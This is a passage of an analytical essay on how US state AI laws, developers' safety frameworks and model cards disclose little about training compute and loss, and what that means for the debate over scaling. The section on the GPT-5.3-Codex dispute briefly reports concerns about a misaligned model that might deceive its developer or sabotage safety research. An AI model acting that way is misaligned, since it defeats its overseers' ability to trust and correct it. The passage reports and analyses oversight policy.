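The two models' predicted losses differ by 0.0146. Increasing compute tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^27, lowers the predicted loss by 0.0211. Not knowing which of the two amounts of compute a run used therefore creates an uncertainty in predicted loss of about 69% of the effect of a tenfold increase, or 70% if that increase starts from 1.1 × 10^26.

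This comparison overstates how much the threshold reveals, because it assumes that the run used no more than 5 × 10^26 operations, while the legal definition has no upper limit. If outsiders know only that a model is covered, its predicted loss could be anywhere from 1.880 down to the formula's floor of 1.817, a range three times as wide as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Realistic compute budgets rule out most of that range, but outsiders have to estimate those budgets from evidence other than the filing.

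A disclosed figure for pretraining compute would need to be accurate to within about 14% to keep the error from compute down to a tenth of the 0.010 gap between the sceptic's and the believer's forecasts at 10^27 operations. The 39% spread in the invented project, which comes entirely from differences in counting, would be too large.

### What outside estimates add

Outsiders already estimate training compute without any help from these laws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, uses two main methods. If a developer has published a model's parameters and training tokens, Epoch can multiply them as in the formula C ≈ 6ND. If not, it can work from the hardware:

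C = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × training time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose Epoch learned that a developer had used about 100,000 chips for about 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and assumed 35% utilisation. It would estimate 2.7 × 10^26 operations. But press reports may give the size of a whole data centre instead of the part used to train this model, and a run's dates are often guesses. With 80,000 chips, 60 days and 25% utilisation, the estimate falls to 1.0 × 10^26. With 120,000 chips, 120 days and 45% utilisation, it rises to 5.6 × 10^26. Either extreme requires all three inputs to be wrong in the same direction, but each value is plausible on its own.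 Predicted loss differs by 0.016 between the two extremes, slightly more than in the earlier comparison.

Epoch expects its most confident estimates to be within about a factor of three of the truth, and its less confident ones to be within a factor of ten or thirty. Even the most confident are far less precise than the 14% margin that a test of halved returns would need. Closed models are the hardest to estimate because their developers usually publish neither the parameter and token counts nor a full account of the hardware. Still, an estimate with a known margin of error has one important advantage over the legal threshold, which is that it has an upper limit.

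Confirmation that a model is above the legal threshold can sometimes narrow an estimate of its compute. If the estimate is 10^26 operations, give or take a factor of three, the true figure could be between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Reliable confirmation that the model is above the threshold would rule out the lower part of that range and cut the uncertainty in predicted loss from 0.025 to 0.011. But if the estimate is 10^27, with the same margin of error, the whole range is already above the threshold and confirmation adds nothing. As developers build larger models, outsiders will learn less and less from the threshold about the runs that matter most to the dispute.

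### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as a test case

If OpenAI had stated whether GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 each exceeded 10^26 operations, the answers would have helped little in the dispute over how much training compute the models used. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was newer and more capable. This was surprising, because each earlier main generation of GPT had used far more compute than the one before. OpenAI did not have to report on either model under SB 53 at release, because Governor Newsom had not yet signed it.

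If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had both exceeded the 10^26 threshold, the public would not have known which used more training compute. GPT-4.5 could have used 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5 only 1.1 × 10^26, or the reverse. If neither had exceeded the threshold, the public could have ruled out runs above that level but still could not have ranked the two models.

The most informative result would have been a "yes" for GPT-4.5 and a "no" for GPT-5, since that would have confirmed Epoch's judgement, but people would still have disagreed about what it meant. A sceptic could say that OpenAI had tried a very large pretraining run, found the results disappointing and retreated to a smaller one. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more at the time by using extra compute for training after pretraining, on a smaller base model. Epoch expected compute to rise again in a later generation. OpenAI may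 also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run for millions of users, whether or not a larger one would have been better.

A disclosure that GPT-5 passed the 10^26 threshold and GPT-4.5 didn't would have contradicted Epoch, but it wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had returned to larger pretraining runs. GPT-5 might have passed the threshold because of its reinforcement learning.

More detailed figures could have narrowed the disagreement. If OpenAI had published the pretraining compute of GPT-4.5 and earlier models, and their loss on the same text, researchers could have checked whether GPT-4.5 fell on the expected curve. A match would have made the sceptic's account of a disappointing pretraining run much weaker, whatever OpenAI chose to do next, while a clearly higher loss than predicted would have been real evidence for it. A threshold can't distinguish these cases because it contains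 no information about loss.

### The cost test that New York dropped

New York's law originally had a second test, based on cost. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. A distilled model counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one such model and spent over $100 million in total on compute to train them.

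The March 2026 amendment removed all three dollar tests. Morrison Foerster notes that it replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the definition no longer includes distilled models. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers. If so, the amendment reduced coverage less than it reduced what the public could learn about training from knowing that a developer is covered.

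The $100 million test for each model would at first have added little to the 10^26 line. Suppose a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second runs at 40% utilisation and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so any model above the compute line also meets the cost test. If the price halves, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, and a developer has to use at least 1.44 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If the price halves again, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^26. The cost test would have raised the minimum compute as computing became cheaper, whereas the present line stays at 10^26 until a legislature changes it.

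The total-spending test made a difference only for companies whose covered models were all distilled, because any company with an ordinary frontier model had already spent over $100 million on it. Still, that test concerned training, while the revenue test concerns sales, including those of affiliates. A phone maker with $40 billion in revenue and one run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is now a large frontier developer, while the start-up with $50 million in revenue and a run of 2 × 10^27 is not. The start-up would almost certainly have qualified under the old definition, because a run of that size would cost more than $2.7 billion at the $2 price. One practical advantage of the revenue test is that outsiders can usually check a listed company's revenue in its accounts, which seldom give the cost of a particular training run.

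The loss of the distillation test also matters because developers can use a very large "teacher" model mainly to produce smaller "student" models that are cheaper to run. If a company releases only a student trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it may not have to publish a transparency report on either model, because the student is too small and the teacher has not been deployed. The December version would have covered the student if its compute had cost more than $5 million. This would have made the student harder to overlook, but it would not have revealed the teacher's compute.

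### California's annual review of the definition

SB 53 includes a process for reconsidering the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November on how to implement SB 53, includes which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

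The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, as well as input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, and how complex that determination is. Finally, it must weigh "external verifiability", aiming for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

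Developers can predict reasonably well whether a model will cross the 10^26 threshold. They know roughly how many parameters and tokens a planned pretraining run will use, so they can calculate its compute before it starts, although later reinforcement learning may push the model over the threshold unexpectedly. Outsiders have much more trouble checking whether a model has crossed it. They would need either the parameter and token counts or the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation, and developers of closed models usually keep these private.

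The department could deal with this by recommending a test based on something more visible, such as revenue or scores on a public benchmark. Coverage would then be easier to check, but it would reveal even less about a company's compute. The department could instead recommend keeping the compute test and giving an independent auditor or a state agency access to the inputs. That would be much more useful for the scaling dispute, because someone outside the company would have confirmed the figures, but the public would benefit only if the auditor or agency could publish them. The Legislature would have to enact either change.

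The Legislature could also adopt several thresholds and require each developer to state which band its model falls in. If the thresholds were 10^26, 3.2 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, outsiders would know the compute of any model between the lowest and highest to within a factor of about three, which is better than many outside estimates. But the predicted loss changes by about 0.012 across the lower band and 0.009 across the upper one. Each change is about as large as the gap of 0.010 between the sceptic and the believer at 10^27, so researchers would still need the actual compute figure.

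## What the published safety frameworks say about compute

Both laws let developers tie their risk tests to increases in compute, and OpenAI once had such a rule. The large developers' frameworks now rely mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents still mention compute to help define terms, but they don't report how much compute any model used.

### Where compute appears now

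On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. Compute matters only in determining which models the framework covers. It covers both frontier models as California defines them and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" as the European Union's AI Act defines them. Readers therefore can't assume that a model OpenAI treats as covered exceeds 10^26 operations, because it might meet only the European definition.

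Compute doesn't determine when OpenAI tests a model. OpenAI evaluates covered models before deployment, and may run lighter tests when it releases an update or believes that a model's risks have materially changed. The same procedure applies to every covered model it deploys, regardless of how much compute was used in training. A model trained with more compute may never go through the procedure if OpenAI abandons it, because the framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The security chapter, which covers measures such as encrypting model weights and restricting access to them, doesn't use compute either.

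On 19 December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said would remain voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to detail its plans to comply with the law. According to the announcement, the framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and sabotage. The announcement doesn't mention compute, although the framework has to apply to models that the law defines by compute.

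Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, mentions compute in a footnote about its threshold for AI systems that automate research. One sign that a model has crossed this threshold is that AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research. The footnote gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, two years of such progress would happen in one, for a scaleup of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

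The threefold figures are only an example, so researchers can't infer from them how fast Anthropic's own compute is growing. To apply this test, though, Anthropic needs a baseline for its normal rate of progress, and researchers would learn a lot if it published one in terms of compute and efficiency. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, but allows it to redact sensitive details, including those about training methods.

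METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies' policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The list dates from between May 2025 and February 2026, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was current. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's thresholds as qualitative accounts of how a model could help someone cause severe harm. Google DeepMind expects the thresholds to change as it analyses each risk, but its framework doesn't give details of that analysis. METR's list gives only the title of xAI's policy, so it doesn't show whether that policy addresses compute.

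Meta's thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta can release a model that offers no significant help, must hold back one that offers significant help, and must stop developing one that could uniquely enable the attack. If Meta stopped a training run under this last rule, the run might still show that scaling had made the model more capable.

### What the old triggers measured

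Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version before a complete rewrite in February 2026. The first version dates from September 2023, and Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of it. These early policies used "effective compute" to decide when a model needed new tests. Anthropic reportedly required them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. OpenAI (2023) set a lower threshold in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, promising tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

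Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. One way to calculate it is to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose a developer uses an improved method to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reaches a loss of 1.859. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the old method would have needed 10^27 FLOP to reach that loss, so the model's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP, about 3.3 times its actual compute.

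A developer that calculates effective compute this way can't use it to test the scaling law. The calculation assumes the formula is right and works backwards from loss to compute, so a graph of loss against effective compute would follow the formula's curve whatever happened in training. The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. At 10^27 FLOP, doubling compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.005, so an error of 0.01 would throw the estimate off by a factor of roughly three to five, enough to set off a twofold trigger by mistake.

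Even an accurate trigger would tell outsiders little about actual compute. Suppose a company announces that it has repeated its tests because effective compute rose 2.2-fold. Any of these changes could be responsible:

| Change in training compute | Gain in efficiency | Change in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times as much | None | 2.2 times as much |
| 1.1 times as much | Twofold | 2.2 times as much |
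| 0.55 times as much | Fourfold | 2.2 times as much |

Readers would know that effective compute had more than doubled since the last tests, but not whether the company had spent more on computing, about the same, or little more than half as much. Five announcements in a row would be more informative, because they would show that effective compute had grown at least 32-fold, and their dates would show how quickly.

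OpenAI's beta framework did not guarantee such a series. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability. A doubling of effective compute was only one occasion for testing, so a test did not prove that a doubling had occurred. The framework also didn't require OpenAI to publish how much effective compute had increased.

One advantage of the rule over tests tied to deployment was that it could have produced results even for training runs that OpenAI later abandoned. It applied before, during and after training, and OpenAI said it would periodically test checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that developers save during a run. If OpenAI had published the results with the reason for each test, outsiders would have had some evidence about failed runs.

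Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) drops the twofold rule. It applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its list of key changes doesn't mention the rule's removal, but its introduction suggests a reason when it says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A company worried about dangerous capabilities could reasonably prefer to test for them directly, since a model might acquire one with very little extra compute.

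The same revision removed compute from OpenAI's description of an AI that can improve itself. The beta's example was a model that could find and validate a twofold gain in compute efficiency on its own. Version 2 instead describes a model that can produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. That would measure the pace of research but not how much compute it used.

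Anthropic's policy also required tests at fixed intervals. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that one round finished three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A fixed schedule is even less informative about compute growth than a compute trigger, because tests come due every six months whether compute has grown tenfold or hasn't grown at all.

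Scaling researchers need information about both the resources used to develop a model and its capabilities, but OpenAI's capability threshold gave them only the latter for Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. Readers learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model with unusually strong cyber abilities, but not whether those abilities came from a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning or better data. Under the old rule, they would have learned something about the resources from an announcement that effective compute had doubled, but nothing about the resulting capabilities.

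### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

If a developer forecasts a model's performance before training and publishes both the forecast and the result, outsiders can test its scaling law directly. Suppose a company predicts a loss of 1.859 for a run of 10^27 FLOP, as the believer would, and the model reaches 1.866. That result is closer to the 1.869 that the sceptic expects. If the company had also predicted a score of 40% on a test of hacking skill and the model scored 55%, readers would know that the skill had improved more than expected, although the loss had improved less.

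OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have included forecasts of a kind, but no commitment to publish a forecast before a training run and report its error afterwards. OpenAI's beta framework came closest to making forecasting routine. In it, OpenAI promised "sustained research related to scaling trends for dangerous capabilities" and assigned a dedicated team to predict changes in catastrophic risk. The team was to report monthly to OpenAI's leadership, its board and an internal advisory group, but OpenAI didn't promise to publish the reports.

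Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework uses forecasts more narrowly. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, it will choose a checkpoint to test during development. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models it expects to reach the highest capability level. It would need some expectation about a model to apply either rule, but it could form one after training had begun. OpenAI promises to publish any context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy", which might occasionally include a forecast, but it reserves the right to summarise or redact what it publishes.

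The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't commit OpenAI to forecasting capabilities. Its nearest equivalent is a promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, has a section for estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with the same code, has no such section. Even if OpenAI did forecast that a model would reach the next tier by June, readers would learn nothing about compute unless it also gave the size of the training run it had in mind.

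Anthropic's experience shows that forecasting dangerous capabilities is difficult even with full access to the data. Its early policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth after a test. Establishing this margin requires predicting what a model scaled up sixfold could do. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It said its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions in future.

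Loss can fall as predicted while a particular skill, such as planning a cyberattack, improves suddenly or hardly at all, so this admission isn't evidence against scaling laws for loss. It does suggest that a failed capability forecast isn't proof that pretraining returns have weakened. Outsiders can't judge how accurate Anthropic's rough predictions were, because the review didn't report them or their errors.

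### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February. The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as "High" risk in cybersecurity. On 10 February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required against a misaligned model, meaning one that might deceive its developer or sabotage safety research.

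SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so violations could lead to a fine. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to the system card, where it had clarified that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently for long periods, and OpenAI's tests and internal experts had not found it in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

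The framework's wording partly supports each side. Its table requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of any model at the High cyber level, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. On a plain reading, the requirement therefore applied to GPT-5.3-Codex if OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale. But an appendix allows OpenAI to satisfy the requirement by showing that a model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. If OpenAI had shown this convincingly, its mistake would have been mainly procedural.

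OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests couldn't rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

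As reported, the dispute was about when a safeguard applied and whether OpenAI had tested autonomy well enough. It did not involve compute, loss or the outcomes of other training runs. A ruling against OpenAI could have clarified the safeguard and testing duties without producing any figures that a scaling researcher could use.

The case does show that outside pressure can enforce a framework's promise when outsiders can check it against published information. The Midas Project could compare a published requirement with a published risk classification. By contrast, outsiders can check a compute trigger only if the developer also publishes its compute. Under OpenAI's old twofold rule, for example, they could not have noticed a skipped test without knowing that effective compute had doubled.

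OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework less than four months after the allegation. The framework omits the disputed requirement and says more generally that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's capabilities and deployment. The dispute may have had nothing to do with the omission, but a developer that risks a fine for breaking its own rules has a reason to write fewer precise ones. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, lists the level of detail in these frameworks as one of California's early choices in carrying out the law.

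## What the reports on individual models contain

A developer's report on a particular model may contain hundreds of measurements, although its safety framework can be complete without any. In the reports from 2026, these measurements are mostly test scores. The reports say very little about how large a training run was or how it went.

### Five documents compared

The table covers five documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2026. It includes two each from Anthropic and Google to show whether a later report adds anything to an earlier one. The fifth is the launch post for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI had the strongest commercial reason to advertise a large training run. "Absent" means that the document's description of training gives neither the figure nor enough information to calculate or bound it.

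| Document | Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Share of reinforcement learning | Failed or repeated runs | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 system card (July) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card (September) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
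| GPT-6 Astra launch post (September) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro model card (February) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash model card (August) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |

Five documents from three companies can't show what Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers disclose. The sample also favours well-known models from companies that were publishing such reports before any law required them, so disclosure for other models may be worse.

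Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages, less than one of which describes training. Anthropic says that it used public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and that it removed duplicates. It gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff and mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" without saying how much. Readers can't tell whether synthetic data made up 1% of the tokens or half.

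The card doesn't confirm that the model passed 10^26 operations either. Anthropic assessed the model under a framework that, like OpenAI's, also serves the European Union's rules, whose threshold is only 10^25 operations.

Anthropic reuses much of this material. Mowshowitz's review of the July card, *Claude Opus 5*, skips the introduction, where Anthropic describes training, because it is unchanged "as usual". A report's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses about training compute. His earlier review, *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model stingy beside the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes, but Anthropic's extra pages contain no information about training compute.

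OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This could describe either a much larger pretraining run or a modest one followed by a lot of reinforcement learning. The post is far more specific about results, reporting 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

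For hardware, software and data processing, two of Google DeepMind's reports refer readers to the company's earlier cards. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, on which the newer model builds, and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers to *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The 2025 card names Google's own chips as the hardware but not how many it used or for how long. It gives neither the number of operations nor any of the inputs to Epoch AI's hardware method.

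The one use of these references is to show which models share a pretraining run. An improvement between two such models isn't evidence that larger pretraining runs produce better models. A researcher who counted Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as separate runs might attribute gains from better reinforcement learning to more pretraining compute.

The clearest statement about shared training runs comes from a document required by the EU's AI Act, not by either state. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model and that each later model in its family builds on it. Researchers can therefore treat the family as one base model.

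The European summary is less helpful on quantity because the EU's template asks for the amount of training text only in broad bands, the highest of which is above 10 trillion tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the optimal amounts of text for training runs of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would both fall in that band. Developers have also been slow to publish their summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published a summary. Google now has one, dated 2 July.

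### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's attempt to measure its own pace of progress is the closest these reports come to scaling evidence. Its policy treats a doubled rate of progress as a sign of automated AI research, so the company checks whether its progress has sped up that much, whether the increase has lasted, and whether AI caused it. A model would also cross the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

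Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the company's internal measures don't show such an acceleration. It rates the model's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 and concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's staff. The Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, explains how Anthropic reaches such conclusions.

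Part of the evidence is the Anthropic ECI, the company's version of an index by Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so models that took different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic fixes the score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. It plots the scores of its best models against their release dates and draws a straight line through those that came before Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

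To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic gives these scores for its three strongest models at the start of September:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

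All three models are above the old trend line by a similar margin. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview caused a single jump, after which progress continued at its earlier rate. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the Mythos Preview results, raised the alternative possibility that progress became permanently faster, noting that the index had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview.

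The two explanations are hard to tell apart after a few months. Suppose normal progress is one point a month and Mythos Preview was five points above the line. Five months later, a model would still be five points above the line if the jump was a single event, and ten points above if the pace had doubled. The difference is five points, while the interval for Mythos 5.1 extends about four points below its score and seven above. Several models in a row give stronger evidence than one, and errors that affect all the models equally would partly cancel, but the index could still easily miss a recent change.

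The scores also change when Anthropic adds tests, because it recalculates the whole index each time. Mowshowitz quotes a score of 162.1 for Opus 5 from its card in July, and 161 for Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. By September, both had fallen by about 1.4 points. The gap between them hardly changed, so the index seems fairly consistent within one report. But comparing the July score for Opus 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would wrongly suggest that the newer model was slightly weaker.

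The rest of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In one test, CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Anthropic removed many of its other indicators of acceleration from the public version of its August risk report because they are sensitive. The company also warns that the indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent change.

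Some of those indicators may come from surveys. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity, the average answer was about fourfold, yet the company estimated that overall progress had accelerated less than twofold. Both estimates could be true. If half of a project is spent waiting for training runs and AI makes staff four times as fast at the other half, the project finishes only 1.6 times as fast. But METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains.

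METR also tested both of the September models before release. For Opus 5.5, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR 2026). Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In the card, Anthropic describes its outside testers' findings as consistent with its own conclusion.

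METR's work on Mythos 5.1 drew on more information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, or to measure how much progress Anthropic had made by using extra training compute.

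That omission matters because Anthropic's line, like OpenAI's loss chart, shows progress against time, not compute. Suppose a company's score rises by 12 points in one year while its training compute triples, and by another 12 points the next year while its compute grows tenfold. A graph against time would show steady progress, but the gain per tenfold increase in compute would have fallen from about 25 points to 12, the kind of decline that a sceptic of scaling predicts. If the company's compute instead grew by a smaller factor each year while its scores kept rising at the same rate, the graph would look the same even though returns to compute were improving.

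Anthropic faces the same problem when it assesses whether AI caused an acceleration. If its compute had suddenly grown much faster, scores might have risen at twice the normal rate without any help from automated research. To rule this out, the company needs to know how much of its progress came from compute. Its researchers presumably have access to the figures, but the card includes only the company's conclusion.

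Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that it believes its own use of recent models "has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If so, progress would have slowed without AI assistance, perhaps because returns on compute are falling, new ideas are harder to find, or Anthropic can't get chips fast enough. A sceptic might reasonably cite the remark as a sign of diminishing returns, but would need figures for compute and loss to show that returns were diminishing.

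### What the test scores can add

Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, so results on dangerous capabilities are the part of these reports most likely to continue. Several models' scores on the same test can show that capabilities are still improving. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary coding test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%, and its successor, released three months later, scored 70.6%.

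It is much weaker evidence about scaling, because models' scores on the same test have little to do with their likely size. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5.5 therefore beat both, although Anthropic sells it as the faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. If Sonnet 5.5 is the smaller model, as its lower cost suggests, it may have gained from training on similar tasks. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised recent models for tasks like its small-model competition, where Mythos 5.1 did unusually well.

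Dangerous-capability scores are also harder to interpret because a developer may not want them to rise. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and the model was worse than Mythos 5 at combining several software flaws into one attack. He also suspects that model size matters for the most dangerous and complex tasks. A researcher can't separate the effects of training and size without knowing each model's size and the tasks it was trained on. At virology, however, Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5.

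Many tests also stop being useful as models improve. Recent Anthropic models beat the best human results on many of the automated tests of AI research, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns also appears saturated, and the company treats the result as inconclusive. An OpenAI model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a better model couldn't score higher.

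Developers often replace a saturated or faulty test with a new version, so the old and new scores don't form a single series. On 6 February, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 to specify that the computer-use scores came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld test. By September the company was using OSWorld 2.0. It also added problems to CoBench between its August risk report and the Mythos 5.1 card, and warned that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable.

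Inference compute makes models harder to compare, even on the same test. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for the kind of work CoBench tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it carried out shorter investigations with the same token budget. The card doesn't give the size of that budget in its discussion of the result, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger one would have put Mythos 5.1 ahead.

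Errors in the stated budget can be just as misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, listed a limit of one million tokens for one test. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. Anyone who used the first version to compare Opus 4.8 with a model actually limited to one million tokens might have attributed an improvement to better training when it came from longer reasoning.

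Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, complains more broadly that nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison on the launch page for Opus 5.5. He accepts that the page is clear and specific, and that it compares the model with Anthropic's own previous one rather than a weaker rival. His objection applies less to public benchmark scores than to Anthropic's private tests, because outsiders can buy access to the model and run the public benchmarks themselves. It applies fully to compute and loss, which customers cannot measure from a closed model's answers.

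### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

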